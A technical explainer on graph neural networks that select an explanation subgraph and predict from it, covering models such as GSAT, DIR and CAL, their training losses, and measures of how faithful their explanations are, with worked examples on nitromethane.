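# Graph models that predict from a selected explanation subgraph, and how faithful their explanations are

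## Models that select a subgraph first and predict from it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that link them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. GNNs also work on social networks, citation records and the grammar trees of sentences. In some GNNs, a selector network picks out part of the input graph, and a predictor network makes the prediction from that part. The user receives the prediction with the selected part as its explanation. For example, the explanation for labeling a molecule "mutagenic" might be three of its atoms.

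Researchers often call such explanations faithful by construction, meaning that the model's design guarantees that they show what the model used. Such a guarantee would be valuable because GNNs are otherwise hard to inspect, and people want to use them in drug discovery and health forecasting, where a wrong explanation can do harm.

### Graphs, messages and the readout

The molecule nitromethane can be written as a graph with seven nodes, one per atom, and six edges, one per bond. Its carbon bonds to three hydrogens and a nitrogen, and the nitrogen bonds to two oxygens. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. The simplest choice here is four numbers, one per element in the order H, C, N, O, with a 1 for the atom's own element and 0 elsewhere, so nitrogen is (0, 0, 1, 0). Edges can also have features, such as whether a bond is single or double.

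A GNN works on these features by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the vectors of its direct neighbours, combines them in a way that ignores their order (a sum or an average, say), and uses the result to update its own vector. In the notation of Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, slightly simplified, one step is

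h(u, t) = update( h(u, t−1), aggregate{ h(v, t−1) : v is a neighbour of u } )

where h(u, t) is the vector of node u after t layers, h(u, 0) is its list of features, and "update" is a function whose weights the network learns in training. Suppose, for illustration, that "update" and "aggregate" are both plain addition. After one layer the nitrogen has the vector (0, 1, 1, 2), which counts itself, one carbon and two oxygens, and each oxygen has (0, 0, 1, 1). After two layers each oxygen has (0, 1, 2, 3). The carbon, two bonds away, has now left a mark on it. After a few layers, then, a node's vector describes a neighbourhood rather than a single atom.

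Graph classification assigns one label to the whole graph, rather than one to each node as some other tasks do. A step called the readout therefore pools the final node vectors into one vector for the graph, again without regard to order. For nitromethane, summing the seven node vectors after one layer gives (6, 5, 4, 4). A last layer turns this graph vector into a probability for each label.

### Explanations after training and explanations built in

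A chemist cannot tell from (6, 5, 4, 4) which atoms determined the prediction, and the learned vectors of a real GNN, with dozens or hundreds of entries, are much harder to read. One response is to train the GNN in the ordinary way and then run a separate "post hoc" explanation method on the finished model. GNNExplainer, a widely used one, searches for a subgraph that shares as much information as possible with the model's prediction, and it has to run a new optimisation for each prediction it explains. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) objects that post-hoc methods take no part in the learning and can therefore give a noisy or misleading picture of how the model reached its output. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) points out that an unfaithful explanation can lead a user to trust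 a misbehaving model, and that it complicates debugging.

The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, so that the model must use it to make its prediction. The literature calls these models self-explainable, intrinsically interpretable or "ante hoc". Their attraction, according to Lin and colleagues, is that the explanations are "those that the model actually used in its computation". The most direct version is a two-stage design that selects a subgraph and then predicts from it. Some self-explainable GNNs instead compare the input with learned prototypes and derive a subgraph from the comparison afterwards.

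### The two-stage model

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write the model as

f(G) = g(e(G))

The selector e maps the input graph G to an explanation subgraph R = e(G), and the predictor g maps R to a label. The rest of G is the complement. Papers also call the selector the extractor, detector or rationale generator, and the predictor the classifier. Both are usually GNNs. The selector gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and a threshold or fixed quota then determines which ones are included in R. If the task is to recognise nitro groups, a good selector might score the nitrogen and two oxygens of nitromethane at 0.95 and the other four atoms near 0. With a threshold of 0.5, R is the nitro group and the complement is the carbon with its three hydrogens.

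The design comes from work on text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set out to build models that justify a prediction by pointing to a few words of the input, which they called a rationale. A rationale had to be short, and it had to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their generator marks each word as in or out, and their encoder predicts from the words that are in. The two train together to minimise the expected value of

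(prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The first term favors accuracy, the λ₁ term favors selecting fewer words, and the λ₂ term favors whole phrases over scattered words. The generator is trained without labels for which words are right. Lei and colleagues tested this method on about 1.5 million beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and other aspects separately. For one beer rated five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On about a thousand reviews with human annotations, their best generator selected 14% of the words as the rationale for appearance, and 96.3% of those words were in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. An attention model, which weights words rather than selecting them, reached 80.6%. According to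 the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method predicted about as well as models that read the full text, while usually keeping at most 30% of it.

In 2020, Lin and colleagues described a graph version with two steps: generate an important subgraph and a subset of the features, then compute the output from them. Because searching all subgraphs of a large graph is infeasible, their model learns an importance probability for every edge and feature and multiplies the input by these probabilities. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) carried over both the idea and the word "rationale". Its model has one module that finds the rationale, by keeping a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges (40%, for example), and another that predicts from it. GSAT, introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable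 Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022), injects randomness into the graph so that only the parts relevant to the label reliably reach the predictor.

### The argument from construction

The clearest statement of the argument also comes from work on text. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found joint training of the two stages unstable and separated them. In their system, FRESH, a model trained on full texts scores the importance of each word, a simple rule or a second model uses the scores to select snippets, and an independent classifier trains only on the snippets. The importance scores need not be faithful explanations themselves, and the classifier can be arbitrarily complex. Jain and colleagues argue that the snippet is still a faithful explanation of the classifier's output "because this was the only text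 available to the predictor".

Put in terms of graphs, the argument runs as follows. The predictor received the nitro group and nothing else. It produced the label "mutagenic". So the nitro group must be the reason for the label. This is appealing partly because it asks for no understanding of how g works inside. It does, however, rest on several premises that the formula f(G) = g(e(G)) does not supply by itself:

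- Nothing from the complement reaches the predictor. A small leftover weight on a discarded edge would be a way in, and so would a node vector that message passing had already mixed with its surroundings.
- The user looks at the same R that the predictor received.
- The predictor gets the label from what R contains. That the selector chose this part of the graph and not another is itself a piece of information, and the argument takes for granted that the predictor does not live off it.
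- The selector would have chosen the same R if the complement had been different. The selector reads all of G, so the complement can influence f through the choice of R even when g never touches it.
- The predictor makes use of all of R. Otherwise the explanation includes parts that had no bearing on the label.

In FRESH, the premise about the complement holds almost automatically, because the classifier's input excludes words outside the snippet. The premise is harder to satisfy in graphs, because message passing spreads information between nodes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. This caution has proved justified for two-stage GNNs, which can predict accurately while violating the premise about content.

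### Sufficiency, necessity and Faith

Testing the claim requires a definition of "the reason" that does not refer to the model's structure. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) use two conditions. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. A strictly faithful explanation meets both conditions. If the explanation for nitromethane is its nitro group, strict sufficiency means that replacing the carbon and its hydrogens with a ring of six carbons would leave the output exactly the same. Strict necessity means that cutting either bond between nitrogen and oxygen would change the output. In both cases, the whole model, including the selector, runs again on the altered graph.

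An ordinary one-stage GNN is injective if it never gives the same vector to two different neighbourhoods or the same output to two different graphs. Injectivity is desirable because it lets the network distinguish more graphs, but it also means that any deletion changes the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, if the permitted changes are deletions, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph classification by such a network is the entire graph. This explanation is the same for every setting of the weights, so the user learns nothing from it about what the network learned. A two-stage model can avoid this problem because its predictor can respond to every detail of R while the complement cannot affect the output. This is probably the best theoretical reason for the two-stage design, though it helps only if the premises above hold.

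Strict conditions are also too severe for everyday comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates a model's reasoning and so loses some information, which means a critic will nearly always find a counterexample. They ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. Azzolin and colleagues provide them by averaging over altered graphs G′:

Suf(R) = average of d( f(G), f(G′) ) over graphs G′ that keep R and alter the complement

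Nec(R) = average of d( f(G), f(G′) ) over graphs G′ that keep the complement and alter R

Here f(G) is the model's probability distribution over the labels, and d measures how much two such distributions differ. A good explanation has a small raw Suf and a large raw Nec. Converting these to exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec) makes higher better for both. The combined score, Faith, is the harmonic mean of the two converted values.

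If altering the complement changes the output by 0.2 on average and altering the explanation changes it by 0.5, normalised sufficiency is exp(−0.2), about 0.82, and normalised necessity is 1 − exp(−0.5), about 0.39. Faith, their harmonic mean, is 0.53, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.61. Faith uses the harmonic mean because it stays closer to the lower score, and it is easy to score well on one measure alone. For example, an explanation that includes the whole graph has a sufficiency of 1 because there is no complement to alter, but if most edges are irrelevant, deleting a few of them will seldom change the output, so necessity will be low.

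The definitions don't specify d or the kinds of alteration, so two Faith scores are comparable only if they use the same d and the same kinds of alteration. If d is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, it cannot exceed 2, so normalised necessity cannot exceed 1 − exp(−2), or 0.86, and Faith cannot exceed about 0.93. In one alternative, from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), the degree of necessity depends on how many alterations of R change the prediction, and reaches 1 when all of them do.

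### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. By this standard, the 96.3% that Lei and colleagues report for beer reviews measures plausibility. It compares the selected words with those that annotators marked, so it would be the same whatever the encoder did with the selected words.

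In a 2026 experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained models whose explanations left out a feature that strongly affected their predictions. They turned images of handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image, and coloured a patch in each of two opposite corners to indicate the digit. They then trained two kinds of two-stage model with an extra penalty that pushed the relevance scores towards 1 on the digit and its immediate surroundings and towards 0 elsewhere. Both models reached about 100% accuracy, and their explanations matched the intended region almost perfectly, with an overlap score (F1) of 99%. To a person checking these explanations, the models would have appeared to rely on the digit. But when the researchers swapped the corner colours for those of another digit, accuracy fell to 0.1% in one model and 3.4% in the other. Guessing among ten digits would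 give about 10%, so the false colours were leading the models to wrong answers, not just making their predictions random. Blacking out the digit also cut accuracy, to 9.6% and 8.7%, so the models apparently relied on the digit as well, although part of the drop may have occurred because the training data contained no graphs like these.

### The recurring datasets

Researchers can measure plausibility only where they know, or think they know, which subgraph is correct. The most common datasets in this literature differ in how well the correct subgraph is known.

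- MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules, each labelled by whether it causes mutations in bacteria. Chemists know some of the responsible groups of atoms. Confusingly, the same name also belongs to a smaller collection of 188 molecules, which Christiansen and colleagues used.
- MNISTsp consists of images of handwritten digits as graphs. Each node is a patch of similar pixels, edges join neighbouring patches, and the usual "right" explanation is the digit itself.
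- SST2 consists of about 70,000 sentences as grammar trees, with words as nodes and positive or negative sentiment as the label. There is no fixed shape to find, and the evidence may lie in one word or run through the whole sentence.
- Motif2 is synthetic: 24,000 graphs, each a base such as a ladder, a tree or a wheel with one small planted shape attached. The shape (a house, a five-node cycle or a "crane") alone determines the label, so the right subgraph is known exactly, and additional test graphs place the same shapes on bases that never occur in training.

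## How the selector scores edges and is trained

The steps below show how GSAT gets from node vectors to a finished mask for nitromethane, whose six bonds are few enough to work through by hand. Other two-stage models differ from GSAT mainly in how they cut the graph and what they add to the training loss.

### Scoring the edges

One layer of the additive message passing used above gives each atom a vector with entries in the order H, C, N, O. Each hydrogen has (1, 1, 0, 0), the carbon (3, 1, 1, 0), the nitrogen (0, 1, 1, 2) and each oxygen (0, 0, 1, 1). GSAT's selector joins the vectors of a bond's two atoms end to end and feeds them to a small neural network, which outputs a number called a logit. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), turns the logit into a score p between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive logits give scores near 1, and large negative logits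 give scores near 0.

A real scoring network has thousands of learned weights. As a stand-in, suppose the selector adds the two atoms' vectors and computes

logit = 0.44 × (2 × oxygen entry − hydrogen entry − 1)

| Bond | Sum of the two vectors | Logit | Score p |
|---|---|---|---|
| N–O (two of these) | (0, 1, 2, 3) | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| C–N | (3, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0.50 |
| C–H (three of these) | (4, 2, 1, 0) | −2.2 | 0.10 |

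A bond's score also depends on the atoms around it. If an OH group replaces one of the hydrogens, the carbon's vector becomes (2, 1, 1, 1) and the score of the C–N bond rises from 0.50 to 0.79, although the bond and its two atoms are unchanged. With more layers, changes further away also affect the score.

GISST, the model of Lin and colleagues, is an exception because it computes scores directly from the raw features. A C–N bond therefore gets the same score in every molecule. This makes the scores easy to interpret, but the selector cannot recognise shapes. If all nodes have the same features, an edge in a ring gets the same score as an edge in a tree. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* omits GISST from its tests on two datasets whose labels depend on shapes, because GISST could not produce meaningful explanations for them. The same paper introduces SMGNN, which keeps GISST's penalties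 but scores edges with a GNN, as GSAT does.

Some selectors score nodes instead. GSAT does this for molecules and digit images, then gives each edge the product of its two nodes' scores, so an edge can score high only if both nodes do. If the nitrogen and both oxygens score 0.95, each N–O bond gets 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

### From scores to a mask

Turning the six scores into a subgraph R requires a selection rule. A threshold rule that keeps scores above 0.5 selects the two N–O bonds. A top-K rule keeps a fixed share of the edges. A share of one third also selects the two N–O bonds, and a share of one half adds the C–N bond. Sampling keeps each edge with probability p. On average this keeps 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.6 bonds, but the result varies from draw to draw. The chance of keeping exactly the two N–O bonds is 0.9² × 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 30%.

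A soft mask keeps every edge and multiplies each message by the edge's score. The predictor starts again from the atoms' raw features, so after one masked layer the nitrogen's vector is its own features plus 0.5 times the carbon's and 0.9 times each oxygen's. This gives (0, 0.5, 1, 1.8). With a hard mask that keeps only the N–O bonds, it would be (0, 0, 1, 2). Under the soft mask, half of the carbon's features still reach the nitrogen, which matters for faithfulness.

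GSAT uses one GNN for both stages, apart from the last layers. In the code in GOOD, a benchmark library for graph models, the GNN first runs on the whole graph to produce the node vectors. The scoring network turns these into edge weights, and the same GNN runs again with every message multiplied by its edge weight. The readout and the final classification layer then produce the label.

### Getting a gradient through the choice

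Both networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss. This procedure fails with a hard mask. If the score of an N–O bond rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the bond stays above the threshold, so the predictor receives the same subgraph and the loss doesn't change. The derivative is therefore zero and doesn't indicate whether the score should go up or down. At the threshold itself, the loss jumps and has no derivative. Top-K selection has the same problem, and so does sampling, because a particular random draw usually gives the same result at 0.90 as at 0.91.

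Lei and colleagues dealt with this in their text model by estimating the gradient from samples. Their method draws random selections of words and makes those that led to a low loss more likely. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because the same loss is used to adjust the probability of every word in the selection, regardless of how much each word contributed to it.

GSAT uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces the yes-or-no draw with a smooth function of the score and some random noise. For a single edge it reads

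α = sigmoid( ( ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(u / (1 − u)) ) / τ )

where u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, τ is a setting called the temperature, and α is the weight that the edge gets in this pass. The expression ln(p / (1 − p)) is the edge's logit. For an N–O bond with p = 0.9, a draw of u = 0.3 gives α = 0.79 at τ = 1, and a draw of u = 0.05 gives 0.32. Rounding α to 0 or 1 would reproduce the original random choice exactly, because α exceeds 0.5 whenever u exceeds 1 − p, and that happens with probability p. But without rounding, α rises smoothly with the logit, at a rate of α(1 − α)/τ. In the case of u = 0.3 the rate is 0.16, so the gradient reaches the selector.

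At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the same draw gives α = 0.999999, practically a hard choice, but the rate falls to about 0.00001. Low temperatures thus bring back the original problem for most draws, and they make the gradient very large for the few draws near the boundary. GSAT uses τ = 1 on all datasets, which makes its training masks quite soft. For the C–N bond, with p = 0.5, the formula reduces to α = u, so its weight is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. When GSAT predicts after training, GOOD's code leaves out the noise and uses p as the weight.

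The relaxation is also used outside explanation methods. UvA DL Notebooks' *SGA* describes it in neural relational inference, where an encoder samples a graph of interactions and a decoder uses that graph to predict how trajectories continue.

Straight-through estimation gives the predictor a hard mask, so it trains on real subgraphs whose edges are either present or absent. The forward pass rounds α, so the N–O bond with α = 0.79 gets a weight of exactly 1. The backward pass ignores the rounding and uses the rate of 0.16. The resulting gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different function from the one that produced the loss. Top-K models can use a simpler method, keeping the scores of the selected edges as weights. This gives the selector a gradient for those edges, but none for the discarded edges unless the complement also enters the loss.

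### Penalties on size and entropy

The gradient of the classification loss alone does not train the selector to leave edges out, because this loss does not penalise scoring every edge 1 and giving the predictor the whole graph. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that graph attention networks, which weight edges but are not usually counted as two-stage models, are trained with only this loss. Two-stage models either add a term to the loss that penalises keeping edges or fix in advance how many edges are kept.

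GISST adds two penalties. Leaving out the matching terms for node features, its loss is

L = CE + λ₁ × mean of p + λ₂ × mean of H(p)

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The means run over the edges of the graph. CE is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The size term, with weight λ₁, grows with every edge's score, so it favours low scores except where CE gets worse without the edge. H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5, so the entropy term favours scores close to 0 or 1. For the six bonds of nitromethane, the mean score is 0.43 and the mean entropy is 0.39. The C–N bond contributes most to the entropy because its score is closest to 0.5.

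The size and entropy terms can push an edge's score in opposite directions. For SMGNN, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* weights the size term at 1.0 and the entropy term at 0.8. With these weights and no influence from the classification loss, scores below about 0.78 fall to 0, while scores above it rise to 1 because the entropy term has the stronger effect in that range. An edge that gets a high score early in training can therefore keep it even if it helps the predictor little.

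The entropy term in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* is almost certainly printed with the wrong sign. The printed term is λ₂ times the mean of p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is minus the entropy, so minimising it favours scores of 0.5. Combined with the size term at SMGNN's weights, it would leave irrelevant edges at a score of about 0.22 rather than 0. Lin and colleagues introduced the penalty to make the scores sparse, and *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* describes the scores of such models as settling at 0 or 1. Its theoretical results don't depend on the sign, since they assume scores of exactly 0 or 1, where the term is zero, but implementing the loss as printed would have the opposite of the intended effect.

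Tai and colleagues write SMGNN's loss with only the size term, so different papers reporting results for "SMGNN" may have trained it with slightly different objectives. In the original version, the penalties start after ten epochs (passes through the training data), presumably so that the predictor can learn to use some edges before the size term removes them. The penalties also have a small overall weight of 0.001.

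At such weights, the penalties reduce accuracy only slightly. On MUTAG, an ordinary GNN of the same type reached 81%, SMGNN and GSAT 79%, and GISST 78%. On the SST2 sentences, the ordinary GNN reached 88% and the three two-stage models between 85% and 86%. On the MNISTsp digits, GSAT did slightly better than the ordinary GNN, at 94% against 92%. Heavier penalties reduce accuracy more. Tai and colleagues varied the penalty weight when training SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset where the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a five-node cycle. Accuracy was around 95% to 97% for small weights, about 93% at a weight of 0.5, and 81% at 1. Strong penalties also make the explanations less stable.

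### GSAT and the information bottleneck

A size penalty assumes that good explanations are small. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* argues that this is often wrong. For example, the group of atoms that makes a molecule insoluble may be a single chlorine atom or may have ten carbons. The paper's method, GSAT, limits the information in the explanation instead of its size.

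The measure is mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Its unit here is the nat, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps what is useful for predicting the label Y and as little else as possible. For an explanation subgraph R of a graph G, that means maximising

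I(R; Y) − β × I(R; G)

where β sets how much a nat of information about the graph costs relative to a nat about the label.

Neither quantity can be computed directly, so GSAT uses bounds. For the label, I(R; Y) is at least H(Y) − CE, where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any input and CE is the cross-entropy. H(Y) is fixed by the data, so training with the ordinary classification loss raises this bound by lowering the cross-entropy.

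For the graph, I(R; G) is the average of ln( P(R | G) / P(R) ). P(R | G) is the probability that the selector picks R when given G, which is easy to calculate from the scores. P(R) is the probability of R over all possible input graphs, which is not. GSAT replaces P(R) with a simple distribution Q that takes no account of the graph's content and includes each edge with the same probability r. The substitution uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero if they are the same and otherwise positive. The exact relation is

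I(R; G) = average over G of KL( P(R | G) ‖ Q ) − KL( P(R) ‖ Q )

The subtracted divergence cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound on the information. Because the selector decides on each edge independently once it has computed the scores, the remaining divergence splits into a sum over edges. GSAT's loss is therefore

L = CE + β × sum over edges of [ p ln(p / r) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p) / (1 − r) ) ]

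With r = 0.5, Q keeps each edge with probability 0.5, and the penalty grows as an edge's score moves away from that value. A score of 1 has a penalty of ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2, or 0.69. A score of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37, and a score of 0.5 has none.

| Score p | Cost at r = 0.5 | Cost at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
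| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

Unlike a size penalty, GSAT's penalty at r = 0.5 is as large for reliably discarding an edge as for reliably keeping it. At r = 0.7, GSAT's usual value, the penalty for discarding is more than three times as large. The scores of edges that don't matter for the label drift towards r, not towards 0. Miao, Liu and Li, who developed GSAT, confirm in the notes to their code that the method does not encourage sparse subgraphs, and that roughly 70% of the edges survive in training at r = 0.7. The explanation consists of the edges that score clearly above the rest, which a user can find by ranking the edges by score.

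R can still carry information about G when the penalty is zero. If every score is 0.7 and r is 0.7, the sum is zero, but R contains about 70% of the graph's edges. The full bound includes a constant that GSAT drops because training cannot change it. This constant comes from pairs of nodes with no edge between them, which Q might link but R never does. Nitromethane has 15 such pairs, counting each once, so at r = 0.5 the constant is 15 × 0.69, or 10.4 nats. The part that depends on the scores is only 1.84 nats (five bonds at about 0.37 each, and zero for the C–N bond). Training therefore reduces the information in the pattern of scores, but it cannot reduce most of what R reveals about the molecule's structure.

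The penalty and the classification loss together pick out the important edges, as Miao and colleagues explain in their notes. Suppose the label depends on a complete nitro group. With all scores at 0.7, both N–O bonds are kept in only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of draws, and the predictor is likely to be wrong in the rest. Raising both scores to 1 solves this. It adds 0.71 to the sum but only 0.12 to the loss, because GSAT sets β to 1 divided by the number of edges. The C–H bonds can stay at 0.7 because losing one does no harm. GSAT starts with r = 0.9 so that few edges drop out at first, then lowers r by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches the final value. Its code computes the penalty from the sampled weight α instead of p. Miao and colleagues found that performance was the same with either, but less sensitive to the settings with α.

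The noise is essential to this design. Mutual information is I(R; G) = H(R) − H(R | G), where H(R) is the overall variety of the subgraphs and H(R | G) is how unpredictable R remains once G is known. Without noise, H(R | G) is zero, so the selector can lower the mutual information only by making the subgraphs less varied, which favours small ones. An earlier model, IB-subgraph, works this way. It is also slow because it must estimate the mutual information from batches of graphs. Training it for 100 epochs on a dataset of possible HIV drugs took about 150 hours, compared with 15 minutes for GSAT.

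To see how much each ingredient contributes, *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* removes them one at a time. The test uses Spurious-Motif, a set of synthetic graphs much like Motif2, except that in a share b of the training graphs the base is of the type associated with the planted shape's class. A model can then do fairly well in training by recognising the base, but in the test graphs the bases are random. The paper measures explanations by AUC, the probability that an edge from the planted shape scores higher than an edge from elsewhere, for which guessing gives 50%. The results for b = 0.5 were:

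| Version | Explanation AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.8% | 51.9% |
| Noise but no penalty | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| Penalty but no noise | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Neither | 63.4% | 43.4% |

The version with the penalty but no noise did worst, probably because a constant weight of 0.7 on an edge removes no information, since the predictor can compensate with larger weights of its own. The evidence for the penalty is weaker than it appears in the table. At b = 0.9, the version without the penalty was more accurate than full GSAT, 49.8% against 44.2%, although both figures varied by more than five points between runs. With a more expressive type of GNN, removing the noise at b = 0.5 lowered the AUC only from 83.3% to 79.7%, but accuracy fell from 68.7% to 51.9%.

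AUC in these tests measures plausibility, and a higher AUC can come with lower accuracy. At b = 0.9, GSAT had an AUC of 83.6% and an accuracy of 39.7% when it started from a GNN already trained in the ordinary way. When it started from scratch, its AUC was 72.0% and its accuracy was 44.2%.

Two later models share GSAT's penalty. Learnable Randomness Injection (LRI), from the same group as GSAT, extends the approach to point clouds, such as sets of particle positions. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) introduced GMT, which changes how the predictor handles the weighted subgraph.

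### Swapping the complement: DIR and CAL

GISST, SMGNN and GSAT train on unmodified graphs. If ladders happen to occur with houses in the training data, a selector that picks ladders can achieve a low loss. DIR (Wu and colleagues) and CAL (causal attention learning) try to prevent this by combining the selected part of one graph with the unselected part of another.

DIR has no penalty on size, because the selector always keeps the same share K of the edges. In training, the model takes the complements of other graphs and combines each of them with R. Let loss(s) be the classification loss when R is combined with complement s. DIR then minimises

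L = mean over s of loss(s) + λ × variance over s of loss(s)

The mean loss measures accuracy, as in ordinary training. The variance term penalises a selection that works well with some complements and badly with others. If three complements give losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.13. Three losses of 0.5 have the same mean but no variance, so they give a lower DIR objective. A selected house should lead to the prediction "house" whether it is attached to a ladder, a tree or a wheel, whereas a selected ladder will fail on graphs where a different shape is attached to it.

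A fixed K works better for Motif2, where the planted shapes are similar in size, than for handwritten digits, where an 8 covers more of the image than a 1. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* reports an explanation AUC on digits of 32% for DIR, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 83% for GSAT. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, with the GNN that DIR's developers had used, GSAT reached 53% accuracy and DIR 40%, even though GSAT does no swapping. GSAT's developers ran these comparisons themselves and could not fully reproduce DIR's published accuracy with their own choice of GNN, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

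CAL uses soft masks and no fixed quota. It gives each edge a weight of p in the explanation and 1 − p in the complement, so a bond with a score of 0.5 belongs equally to both. As Tai and colleagues write it, the loss is

L = CE(R) + β × KL( prediction from complement ‖ uniform ) + γ × CE(R with another graph's complement)

CE(R) is the classification loss for the prediction from the explanation. For the β term, a separate output layer, or head, predicts the label from the complement alone and is trained to give every label equal probability. With two labels, a complement that yields probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.37. The formula is the same as GSAT's penalty at r = 0.5, applied to labels instead of edges. For the γ term, CAL swaps the complement's vector for the complement vector of another graph in the same batch, and the target is still R's label. Because CAL mixes vectors,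 it doesn't have to build new graphs, whereas DIR has to take graphs apart and reassemble them during training.

The β term is meant to move all useful information out of the complement and into R, but a head that ignores its input and always outputs equal probabilities satisfies it just as well. Nothing in the loss rewards the head for predicting the label, so a value of zero does not prove that the complement is uninformative.

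| Model | What it scores | Mask in training | Added to the classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | Edges and features, from raw features | Soft | Mean score and entropy |
| SMGNN | Edges, with a GNN | Soft | Mean score and entropy, after a warm-up |
| GSAT | Edges or nodes, with a GNN | Random, relaxed with Gumbel-softmax | Divergence from r |
| LRI | Points, with a GNN | Random | Divergence from r |
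| DIR | Edges, with a GNN | Top K | Variance of the loss across swapped complements |
| CAL | Nodes and edges, with a GNN | Soft, with 1 − p for the complement | Uniform target for the complement, and loss on mixed graphs |

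## When a prediction depends only on the selected subgraph

Two of the premises behind the argument from construction together guarantee that deleting parts of the complement leaves the prediction unchanged. One is about the predictor and the other about the selector, and neither is enough alone.

### The two-condition guarantee

Stated exactly for R = e(G), the two conditions are:

- Closed predictor: the output of g depends on R and on nothing else in G.
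- Selector stability: e(G′) = R for every graph G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G. These are the graphs that remain when someone deletes any part of the complement and leaves R whole.

For any such G′, the prediction is

f(G′) = g(e(G′)) = g(R) = f(G)

The middle step follows from stability, because the selector returns R again. Because the predictor is closed, g(R) has the same value in both cases, whatever surrounds R. R is therefore sufficient against removals from the complement, which change neither the label nor any output probability.

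If R is the nitro group of nitromethane, the complement has four bonds, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to keep or delete them. One of the 16 resulting graphs is R alone, for which stability reduces to a property called self-consistency. A complement of 40 edges allows more than a trillion combinations, so nobody can establish stability by checking them all.

Azzolin and colleagues give a more general form of the argument, which assumes that the selector is stable under whichever alterations the user cares about. The choice of alterations matters because a selector that passes all 16 removal tests could still return a different subgraph when the carbon and its hydrogens are replaced with a ring of six carbons.

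The guarantee also allows R to be larger than necessary. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* relates sufficiency to prime implicant explanations. A prime implicant explanation is a subgraph that fixes the prediction no matter which other parts of the input graph are added back, and that loses this property if anything is removed from it. An explanation has a perfect sufficiency score against removals exactly when it contains a prime implicant explanation. The two conditions therefore ensure that R contains one, but R may also contain edges that aren't needed to fix the prediction.

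### Why neither condition is enough alone

The selector from the previous section's worked example is unstable. It gave the C–N bond of nitromethane a score of 0.50, so a rule that keeps only scores above 0.5 left this bond out, and R was the two N–O bonds. Deleting one C–H bond changes the carbon's vector from (3, 1, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1, 0). This raises the C–N bond's logit to 0.44 × (4 − 2 − 1) = 0.44 and its score to 0.61, so R now has three bonds. A closed predictor that responds to the carbon can therefore change its label because a hydrogen is missing, although no hydrogen was ever in R.

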